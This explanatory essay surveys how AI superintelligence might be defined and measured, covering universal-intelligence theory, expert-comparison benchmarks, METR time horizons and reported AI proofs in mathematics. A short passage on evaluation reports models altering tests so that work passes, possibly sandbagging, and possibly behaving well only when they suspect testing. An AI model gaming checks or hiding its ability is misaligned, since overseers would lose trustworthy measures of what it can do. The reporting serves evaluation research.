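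The ten-faculty framework has no total score. Each system gets a profile that shows its percentile among people for each faculty, and the interpretation depends mainly on the lowest percentiles. A system below the human median in even one faculty is likely to struggle with some real work. One above the median in all ten is likely to do well in many situations, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. This is close to judging a system by its lowest score, using thresholds such as the median and the 99th percentile.

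A profile still requires combining scores, because someone has to turn the results of dozens of memory tests into one position for memory. Burnell and colleagues say the simplest way is to aggregate the results of the separate tests. They also suggest item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. It uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability, so solving a question that nearly everyone gets wrong counts for more than solving an easy one.

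Even a perfect profile of a system's faculties would not show how well it can work in a given field. A system could be at the 99th percentile for reasoning, memory and attention and still know too little about anaesthetics to keep a patient alive. Burnell and colleagues accept this and say it is still essential to test a system on the actual work before deploying it. For a definition that covers "every field", a list of occupations or tasks is a more direct test than a list of faculties, but it is much longer and goes out of date sooner.

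### Joining benchmarks together

Benchmarks also stop distinguishing the leading systems once those systems get nearly everything right. Researchers then replace them with harder tests that older systems would mostly fail. A record of progress over ten years therefore has to combine scores from different tests taken by different systems.

Genewein and colleagues recommend benchmark stitching, a method that Ho and colleagues published in 2025. It combines results from different models and benchmarks so that researchers can extrapolate a trend in capability. Genewein and colleagues also cite the same work's estimate that algorithmic progress reduces the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about sixfold each year.

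A long trend like this is useful for forecasting because it can continue after individual tests become too easy to be informative, but it is less useful for deciding whether a system has surpassed people. That would require people to take the same tests, and even then the overall trend could rise while ability in one field did not improve.

### Every task a computer could set

All of these methods depend on somebody's list of fields. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to avoid this by including every task that a computer could set. They understand intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment sends the agent observations and rewards, and the agent responds with actions. A game of chess is an environment, with a reward for winning. They define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

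Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbols mean the following:

- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
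- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Legg and Hutter justify giving simpler environments more weight by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligent person asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

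The measure gives narrow systems low scores. Deep Blue would get an excellent reward in chess, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue could do nothing in other environments. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue would score below a very basic learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because that learner would pick up simple patterns in almost every environment.

Hutter's theoretical agent, AIXI, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment it might be in, assigns higher probabilities to simpler ones, updates those probabilities on what it observes, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. Genewein and colleagues place it at the top of the scale of intelligence, above any superintelligence that anyone could build.

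Universal intelligence is a weighted average across environments. AIXI, the theoretical maximum, has the highest average but doesn't get the highest reward in every environment. Legg and Hutter give the example of a player who gets ten dollars each time he says "yes", until the thirteenth round, when "yes" gets him shot. A player clever enough to notice the pattern dies, while one who misses it might say "no" and live. If superintelligence in "every field" meant beating every rival in every possible environment, even AIXI would not qualify.

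### Why nobody can use the universal measure directly

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because that requires finding the shortest program that describes each environment. To find it, one would have to know which shorter programs eventually produce the right output, and no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish. Researchers can approximate the measure by testing agents on a sample of environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) does this because the original definition is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

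Υ also has no human score, so it can't show that a machine is superhuman. Legg and Hutter think people would do well in very simple environments, but they don't know how people would do in complex ones, and they suggest that some learning algorithms might not be far behind.

The choice of a reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs, is a deeper problem because the length of the shortest program depends on it. Switching to another computer changes all the lengths by at most a fixed number of bits. Legg and Hutter regard this as minor, but the lengths are exponents in the formula, so a difference of 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

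Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how much the choice of reference machine can matter. They picked an arbitrary way of behaving and constructed an environment that acts normally as long as the agent keeps to it, but gives no reward ever again after the first departure. They then chose a reference machine that gives this environment an enormous weight. An agent that maximises its score on that machine follows the arbitrary behaviour unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. With suitable machines, AIXI can score close to the minimum and any computable agent close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

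Their machines are deliberately perverse and nobody would choose one in practice, but nobody has found a principled way to pick out the natural machines. The choice of weights that Legg and Hutter hoped to remove therefore remains, as a choice of machine.

Agreeing on a reference machine would still leave another problem. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine almost the whole score, although nearly all environments are more complex. A 100-bit program is about as long as a dozen typed characters. The fields where people most want to know whether an AI is superhuman, such as drug design or diplomacy, surely take more than that to describe, so they would hardly affect the score.

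Genewein and colleagues consider narrowing the measure to tasks of current and future human interest. That would make it more relevant, but someone would have to decide what interests people, and a strict cut-off would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI. For these reasons, they use the measure only as an informal guide. They also point out that AIXI is a learning method, so its proper counterpart is an AI model's design and training procedure. A trained model should be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same data.

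Hector Zenil of King's College London led a team that turned similar ideas into a practical test. According to Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), in which Zenil explains the test, it measures how well a model compresses data into a short description and predicts what comes next. He defines superintelligence as flawless abstraction and prediction wherever prediction is possible. Some newer language models did worse than older ones, which he believes is because developers tune them for tests based on human intelligence.

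The result shows that two scales can rank the same models in opposite orders, but not that the newer models are less intelligent overall. The same article describes an amateur using ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old mathematical problem, which is evidence against a general decline. Zenil's definition avoids human scores, but it still depends on a list of just two abilities. It also sets a different standard from the usual definitions, because a system could outperform the best people in every field without being flawless.

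### A significant lead can be a small one

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* contains the most explicit formal criterion for superintelligence among these proposals. It can't rely on the geometric mean for this, because each of the ten scores stops at 1, a level that may represent no more than the performance of a team of experts. It therefore sorts tasks into families and compares the system with expert teams in each one:

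m = (q_A − q_H) / (s / √n)

Here q_A and q_H are the average quality of the system's work and the experts' work, s is the standard deviation across tasks of the difference in quality, and n is the number of tasks in the family. The system counts as superhuman in a family if m reaches a threshold, which the paper suggests setting at 2.

A system can pass any threshold based on standard errors with a small lead if there are enough tasks. With a standard deviation of 10 points and a family of 400 tasks, a one-point lead is a margin of 2 standard errors, so if experts average 80 out of 100, a system that averages 81 would count as superhuman.

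In a family of five tasks, the fewest the scale allows, the same system would need a lead of about 9 points. A company that wanted to call its system superintelligent could lower the required lead by using more tasks.

A better criterion would specify how large the lead must be, as the AI Futures Project's definition does, and use the statistical test only to check that the lead isn't due to chance.

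The criterion can also be too strict, because it requires the system to reach the threshold in every family. If a system's true margin were 3 in each of 20 families, sampling error would give it about an 84 per cent chance of passing any one of them, but only about a 3 per cent chance of passing all 20. Allowing one failure would raise that to about 15 per cent. The paper mentions a 95 per cent quota only as a reminder, and its formal rule still requires a pass in every family.

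Other conditions have little to do with outperforming anyone. For example, the system must keep adding new tools or improving itself at a certain rate, so a machine that beat every expert team by a huge margin and then stopped changing would fail. This requirement might be reasonable in a scale of autonomy, which the paper set out to build, but it isn't part of what most people mean by superintelligence.

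### Is general intelligence the wrong target?

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* rejects the search for a general score. It argues that people think their intelligence is general because they can't see the tasks they are incapable of. Its example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player in history, who plays poorly compared with an ordinary chess program. A list of fields based on human activities would miss many tasks that people can't do but a machine might do well.

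The paper also argues that specialised systems outperform general ones. A system that has to both predict how proteins fold and fold laundry will probably be worse at each task than a system built for that task alone, because it has to divide limited resources between the two. In support, the paper cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every problem.

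The theorem is weaker support than it looks, because it concerns performance averaged equally over all possible problems, most of which have no pattern to learn. Real problems share a lot of structure, and a method that exploits it can do well on many of them. The argument about limited resources is stronger, but it doesn't rule out superintelligence. A general system could hand protein folding to a specialised program, and the paper itself suggests combining specialists. Burnell and colleagues would test such a system as a whole, with its built-in tools.

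Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk dispute the claim that people are not general. According to the paper, they say the claim confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. The paper answers that nobody has unlimited time or memory. Both points can be true, since Hassabis and Musk are describing what a brain could learn in principle, while the paper is describing what people manage in a lifetime. What people manage in a lifetime matters more for comparing machines with experts.

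The paper would instead measure how quickly a system learns new tasks. That is worth knowing, especially in jobs that change quickly, but it doesn't solve the problem of combining abilities in different fields. A system might learn a board game in an hour and bookkeeping in a month, while a person takes a year to learn the game and six months to learn bookkeeping. Somebody would still have to choose the tasks and decide how much each counts. The paper restricts them to tasks with "utility" but doesn't define the term.

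Another objection is that the word "intelligence" is ambiguous. Bostrom's 2014 book arguably uses it in three senses: the ability to do the whole range of human cognitive tasks, a single quantity that can go up or down, and skill at prediction and planning. An argument that moves between these senses can go wrong. When Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would be better than people at designing AI, he relies on the first sense, since designing AI is one of those tasks. When he models intelligence as growing faster and faster, he needs the second, a single quantity that feeds its own growth. If intelligence is a collection of separate skills, there may be no such quantity.

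The objection is fair, but rapid self-improvement could still happen. An AI could improve several skills at once, or only those that matter for AI research, and each improvement could speed up the next. The objection does undermine the inference from rapid self-improvement to superiority in every field. A system that had become extraordinarily good at designing AI might still be mediocre at negotiation, unless it also used its skill to fix that weakness. Morris and colleagues allow that a sufficiently advanced system might do this and end up with no relative weaknesses, though they expect jaggedness to last.

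Genewein and colleagues reply to demands for a precise definition by treating intelligence as a continuum. They don't say exactly where AGI ends and superintelligence begins. To study how AI might develop beyond human level, they only need the two to be far apart. Similarly, people can discuss tall buildings without agreeing on the height at which a building becomes tall.

The reply works better for vague thresholds than for the choice of scale. Height is one quantity, so any two buildings can be compared. If one AI is better at biology and another is better at law, nobody can say which is further along the continuum without first deciding how much weight to give each field. The weights don't affect the ranking if one system is better than the other in every field.

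## How is AI tested against experts, and what have the tests found?

Any rule for combining results across fields needs a score for each field, and those scores come from tests in which an AI and some people do the same work. How researchers run a test can determine whether the AI or the people score higher.

### Running a fair comparison

Suppose researchers want to know whether an AI drafts commercial leases better than property lawyers do. They should take the tasks from lawyers' recent files, before anyone knows which ones the AI is good at. If they invent the tasks themselves, the tasks may be tidier than real ones, with every fact on one page and a client who never changes his mind.

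The testers next need to recruit lawyers to compare with the AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, calls for developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. A lawyer on a flat fee has little reason to read a draft twice, so part of the fee should depend on quality. Otherwise the AI may do better only because the lawyers made little effort.

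Under the standard, researchers should also report what resources the people had and how their test differed from the AI's. In the lease test, both sides should get the same documents, but equal time is harder to define. The AI may finish a draft in four minutes, which is too little time for a lawyer to do useful work. If the AI gets a whole day, as the lawyer does, it can write a hundred drafts and pick one. The researchers could give both sides the same spending limit, or report results at several time limits.

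Graders should not know who wrote which draft. Hiding the names may not be enough, because people who use chatbots every day can often recognise a chatbot's style. All the drafts should therefore have the same format. At least two people should grade each draft. If they often disagree, a narrow win may reflect the choice of graders.

If the AI wins 55 of 100 comparisons, the standard error is about 5 percentage points and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 45 to 65 per cent, so the lawyers could still be better. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way takes about 400 leases. At eight hours a lease and $150 an hour, the lawyers alone would cost $480,000, which helps explain why researchers settle for small human samples. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developers who skip the human comparison should explain why it was inappropriate or infeasible and offer another point of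 reference.

### Finished work and whole projects

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval tests AI on the kind of work that professionals hand to a client or a boss. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) draws its tasks from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, in 44 occupations across the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals also grade the results by comparing the AI's product with a human expert's.

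In October 2025 the best models were approaching the experts in quality and improving at a roughly steady rate. Later models have presumably gone further. But each comparison is with an experienced professional, who may not be an outstanding one, so even a system that won every comparison would not have shown that it could beat the best. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that models did better with more reasoning, more context and better scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps), so a GDPval score reflects both the model and its set-up.

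The results look much worse for AI when it has to deliver a whole project. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, used real freelance jobs. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the 240 jobs are worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. They include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. One asks for a dimensioned floor plan, furniture layouts and photorealistic pictures of a bathroom, based on a scanned plan, photographs and a list of measurements.

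Human evaluators compare each AI result with a paid professional's version. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's version is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index launched in 2025. Eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1 per cent, ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at 8.3 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3 per cent.

The evaluators had scored only 218 of Fable 5's 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. Its success rate of about 16 per cent corresponds to 35 successes, and would still be 14.6 per cent if it had failed all 22 missing projects. Sampling error adds more uncertainty, about 5 percentage points either way. Even at the top of that range, about 21 per cent, the client would have been better off with the freelancer on nearly four projects in five.

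Newer models still fall short of experts on some work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research institute. None met the institute's standard for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of overall capability.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then had AI agents attempt the same ones. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it is expected to complete half the time. It isn't how long the model can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people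 on the tasks they complete.

The horizon comes from a curve fitted to each model's successes and failures. In a simple form, the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50 per cent horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.

AI time horizons are much shorter when the work must be more reliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR put the leading public models of early 2026 at about 12 hours for 50 per cent success and 1.5 hours for 80 per cent. A β of two thirds fits both figures, and with it the formula gives about 27 minutes for 90 per cent success and 44 seconds for 99 per cent. The last figure is an extrapolation and should not be taken literally. METR does not report a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring it would take many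 more short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. Still, a firm that needs work to be right nearly every time can't plan around the 12-hour figure.

An agent's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length, even near its 50 per cent horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of an agent based on GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

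Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes in early 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. By then, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cites the news site The Information. Faisal also reports that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

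METR's human testers are software, machine-learning and security professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, but they lack the background knowledge of someone already working on the project. A bug that takes a new contractor two hours might take the person who wrote the program ten minutes. METR therefore thinks its times are probably too long for an expert in an ordinary job. However, METR averages only the successful attempts, which biases the times downward. If three of five experts give up on a task, its recorded length comes from the two who succeeded.

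Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the human sample is small and biased, and that the tasks are unrealistic. Few of them penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource, and none involve working with or against anyone else. Witkin concludes that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. These are good reasons to distrust the absolute numbers but weaker reasons to distrust the trend, since an error that made every task look twice as long would double every horizon without changing the growth rate. The trend would be wrong if the error grew with task length, which is possible because long jobs usually depend more on context.

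### TasteVal and the best human attempt

Most of the tests above require a product or a working program. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests the ability to design experiments and draw conclusions from them, which is part of what researchers call taste. It has eight open-ended tasks that resemble research at leading AI companies. The model chooses an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the result, and the model decides what to try next. Every model works with the same coding agent, so being a better programmer gives it no advantage. An attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on an Nvidia H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time.

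Jaffe and Sherburn measure how much computing a model needs for experiments to reach the expert's score. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models they tested, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt. Where the expert needed 40 chip-hours, the model would need about 17. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37, or about 35 to 9 chip-hours, so Opus 5.5 was probably ahead, but by an uncertain amount. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts.

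The study spread 24 experts over eight tasks, with at least two on each. If each expert attempted one task, the model had to beat the best of about three people per task on average. By the best-of-*n* calculation, the best of three should be about 0.85 standard deviations above the average expert, compared with 1.95 for the best of 24.

Progress has sped up by one of the study's measures but not by another. The leading models' efficiency doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since. Their final scores have kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Both can be true if results come quickly at first and then slow down, as they often do in research. A model could reach the expert's final score in half the time, spend the other half trying to improve on it, and end up only slightly ahead.

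### Why the tests disagree

Each test has its own idea of what a task is and of what it means to do as well as a person.

| Test | What the system has to do | Human standard | How it is scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Produce one piece of professional work | An experienced professional's version | Professionals compare the two |
| Remote Labor Index | Deliver a whole freelance project | The paid freelancer's version | Share of projects at least as good |
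| METR time horizons | Complete a self-contained, mostly technical task | None to beat; experts' times set the difficulty | Mostly automatic pass or fail |
| TasteVal | Plan experiments within a computing budget | The best of at least two experts on each task | Computing needed to match the expert's score |

Task length explains part of the disagreement between tests. Suppose a project has ten steps, all of which must be right, and an agent gets each step right five times in six. If errors are independent, the agent will complete about 16 per cent of such projects, close to Fable 5's result on the Remote Labor Index. On a test of single steps, it would score 83 per cent. People also make mistakes at each step, but they often notice and correct them.

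The agent's tools also affect its results. Many of the freelance jobs require 3D modelling or video software with a graphical interface, which agents still operate badly. Tests that accept text or code don't measure this weakness, so the same model can look close to expert level on one test and far below it on another.

Benchmarks also usually put everything the system needs into the instructions, whereas an employee draws on background knowledge, such as which client hates surprises or why last year's spreadsheet has a strange column. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work than METR's trend would imply. At 80 per cent success, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasts based on that trend predicted. Company data are a useful check on benchmarks,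 but they can be biased too. If staff break large jobs into small pieces before handing them over, the records will contain mostly short tasks even if the AI could have managed longer ones.

Whether AI or people do better can also depend on the budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that a further 1 per cent improvement cost about $2,500 of human work, and let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run looking for improvements. It then calculated each model's expenditure horizon, the budget at which AI and people get equal value. The AI is a better buy than people only when the budget is smaller than this.

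The horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 sped up training by about 1 and 1.5 per cent respectively, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. These results are much less favourable to AI than TasteVal's, partly because the models were older than Opus 5.5. New improvements were also harder to find in the contest because the volunteers had already made the easy ones. A company choosing between AI and a research team would want to know how both perform at its own budget.

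### Work that is easy to check

Every test of AI against experts needs a way to tell good work from bad. Code can be checked automatically by running it to see whether it produces the right results. Developers can use the same check in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Work that is easy to check is therefore easier both to test and to train for, so benchmarks made up of such work will tend to overstate what AI can do on tasks that are harder to check.

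METR's November 2026 update included some tasks that depend more on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same models had done a week's worth of programming, though the judgement tasks described here are of only two kinds.

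In earlier studies, METR found that AI agents' results drop substantially when it judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. A program can pass every test and still be so badly organised that nobody wants to maintain it.

Anthropic measured judgement more directly with TASTE, a benchmark unrelated to TasteVal. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the system picks the one in each pair that it thinks experienced researchers preferred. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Claude Fable 5 scored 48 per cent with little reasoning and 60 per cent with the most reasoning, against an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers. With 92 pairs, the standard error on the model's score is about 5 points, so its best result is barely distinguishable from guessing but clearly below the human figure.

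However, a reader commented on *TASTE* that the researchers who set the preferred answers had an advantage, because they could discuss and revise their scores while the models could not. The reply agreed, but defended varying the models' reasoning effort as a more principled way to test them. Before the discussions, the raters' preferences matched those of other researchers only 53 per cent of the time, so a model that disagrees with one researcher's first impression may not be showing poor judgement.

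### When systems outgrow their tests

In January 2026, METR acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. Claude Opus 4.6 then solved some of the hardest. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that to find a model's limit, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't, and it was running out of tasks that were too hard. METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable, and the November update added longer tasks.

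Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic subjects, was meant to last longer than earlier tests. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in early 2025, in a paper of the same name, the best model scored 8 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 per cent with tools. The first score was low partly because Phan and colleagues had rejected questions that the leading models of the time could answer.

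An exam score like this is the share of questions answered correctly, not a comparison with practising experts. As with MMLU, no single expert could be expected to know every subject. The questions also have short, settled answers, so they don't test the ability to decide which question to ask or find out why an experiment failed, which takes up much of a working chemist's week.

Published questions can also end up in training data, and a model that has seen the answers may recall them instead of working them out. Patwardhan and colleagues released 220 of their tasks so that others could use them, which makes it easier for those tasks to enter training data. Jaffe and Sherburn kept theirs secret, which protects the test but prevents outsiders from checking whether the tasks are fair.

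Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, reported that the model occasionally said during evaluations that it suspected a test. This is mainly a problem for tests of behaviour, since a model might behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. It could also distort tests of ability if a model tried harder than usual or deliberately held back.

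Cheating already distorts the results of AI tests. A model asked to make a program pass its tests may alter the tests instead. According to Metavert, METR reviewed successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16 per cent of those runs illegitimate. METR looks for cheating with automated searches and human reviewers, but a more capable model could presumably hide it better.

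### Grading work better than the grader's

A grader doesn't always have to be as skilled as the system being tested. Anyone who knows the rules can see who won a chess game, and a computer can check a formal proof that no living mathematician could have found. Grading becomes difficult when the work takes as much skill to judge as to produce.

Suppose an AI always gives better legal advice than a leading lawyer, but the graders can identify the better advice in only 70 per cent of cases. The AI will win 70 per cent of the comparisons. An AI whose advice was better only 70 per cent of the time would get the same score from perfect graders. A 70 per cent score could therefore come from a system far above the experts or from one merely ahead of them.

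Using experts' opinions as the answer key is worse, because it can penalise a system for being right. If the experts are correct about 85 of 100 research proposals, a perfect judge agrees with them 85 times, while a system that copies all their judgements, including the mistakes, agrees 100 times. On a benchmark such as TASTE, a model with better judgement than the researchers could score lower than one that had only learned their preferences. Models' present scores are too low for this to be the most likely explanation for them, but it would become a serious problem if models overtook the researchers.

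Using another AI to grade the work doesn't necessarily help. On the Remote Labor Index, AI judges ranked the models in the right order but gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score that human evaluators gave it, and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a building whose 3D model was flawed. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right software and inspect the geometry, which AI judges do badly for the same reason that AI workers do.

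Researchers can avoid the problem by scoring results instead of opinions. TasteVal does this by measuring how far a model's experiments get, so the graders don't need better ideas than the model. Researchers can also check a weather forecast against the next day's weather, and a drug against what happens to patients. But a drug trial takes years, and it may take longer to find out whether a new research direction was worthwhile. By then, the developer will probably have replaced the system that proposed it.

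## In which fields has AI already passed the best people?

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that AI can outdo the best people at difficult work, because the problems mathematicians have tried and failed to solve are public, and a computer can check a proof that nobody can follow.

### Mathematics

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which helps mathematicians estimate how many prime numbers lie below a given size. It states that the function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is one half. Mathematicians had long believed it but could not prove it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with an internal version of Claude.

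The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of an argument. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the kernel exists in several programming languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran the proof through several independent checkers and certified it as correct a day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Lean would also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem, but International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that two other tools confirmed that the theorem matched the standard statement of the hypothesis.

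Alpöge and Claude both contributed. In a letter quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he chose to combine two ideas from a simpler "toy" problem and guided Claude to the matching situation in the real one. He writes that Claude then "far outpaced" him. The Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, in a New York Times article quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

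Nobody knows how far Claude would have got without Alpöge's guidance. Anthropic describes an earlier attempt in which Claude was asked to prove the hypothesis and failed, but found a related result. The successful attempt had Alpöge's guidance but may also have used a better model, so comparing the two attempts doesn't show how much the guidance mattered.

A person working without AI may also have been close. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof of more than 900 pages that had taken him almost 12 years. Brian Conrad, who supervised his doctorate, called it credible and without major gaps, though Masullo himself says it isn't fit to submit. If Masullo's approach works, Alpöge and Claude were faster, but a person could eventually have reached the result without AI.

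AI had less mathematical help with the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The open question was whether the equations allow a flow that starts out smooth to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model proved in September that they do, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

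OpenAI's researchers chose the problem, asked some groups of agents for a proof and others for a disproof, and moved agents from other problems once a smaller team had solved a related question. They also passed findings between groups. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, the researcher Dan Roberts compared this job to a bumblebee's cross-pollination. The agents produced the findings, so the researchers seem to have managed the work and contributed very little mathematics.

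The agents needed 88 hours. If all 10,000 had worked throughout, their total would be 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. A research field is therefore a better comparison than an individual, and the field had been stuck on the question since the 1930s. On this one problem, the agents arguably met the collective standard of Genewein and colleagues, although they could read decades of the field's work.

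Physicists use the equations of Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four known forces, and the predictions are extremely accurate, but nobody had shown that the quantum theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. An unreleased OpenAI model proved this for the pure theory, which leaves out matter particles such as quarks. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026). They also said that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind it.

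Tadeusz Balaban did much of that work in the 1980s. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, as saying that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. If so, the model's main advantage was that it could do an enormous amount of technical work along a route that a person had found. The Riemann proof may contain more new ideas. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis used many ideas that people had already toyed with, but that the full proof looked completely different to him at first glance.

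The second half of the Yang–Mills prize problem remains open. It asks for a proof that the theory has a mass gap, meaning its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University denies that OpenAI has solved even the first half, because the official rules don't accept a proof of "weak existence" alone. Such a proof shows that a series of approximations has at least one limit, but it doesn't establish the limit's properties. The theorem is valid whether or not Woit is right about how much of the prize problem remains.

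Another of OpenAI's results went against expert opinion. The exponential time hypothesis is, roughly, that for certain logic puzzles the time any program needs must grow exponentially with the puzzle's size. Hundreds of research papers relied on it. According to The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*, an OpenAI system proved the hypothesis false, and Lean verified the proof. Computer scientists grading this answer by their own beliefs would probably have marked it wrong.

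AI has helped to solve hundreds of long-standing problems since September, but AI laboratories rarely say how often their models fail. OpenAI started its September project by trying every open Millennium Prize problem and announced a solution to only one. Mathematicians hadn't solved the others either, so these failures don't put AI behind them, but a list of only the solved problems overstates how reliably AI solves such problems.

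AI is much less impressive at explaining its proofs. Fields medalist James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Yang–Mills committee doesn't claim to fully understand the model's 1,147-page written argument. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reported that a Cambridge team found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes differs from the proof in the accompanying paper. The team thinks the Lean version is a real solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two solutions.

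AI has therefore passed the best people at proving theorems that somebody has already stated, though people usually choose which theorems to attempt and a mathematician sometimes guides the proof. Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking and explain the answers to others, and the recent results are much weaker evidence of AI's ability at those tasks.

### Cryptography, old ciphers and hurricanes

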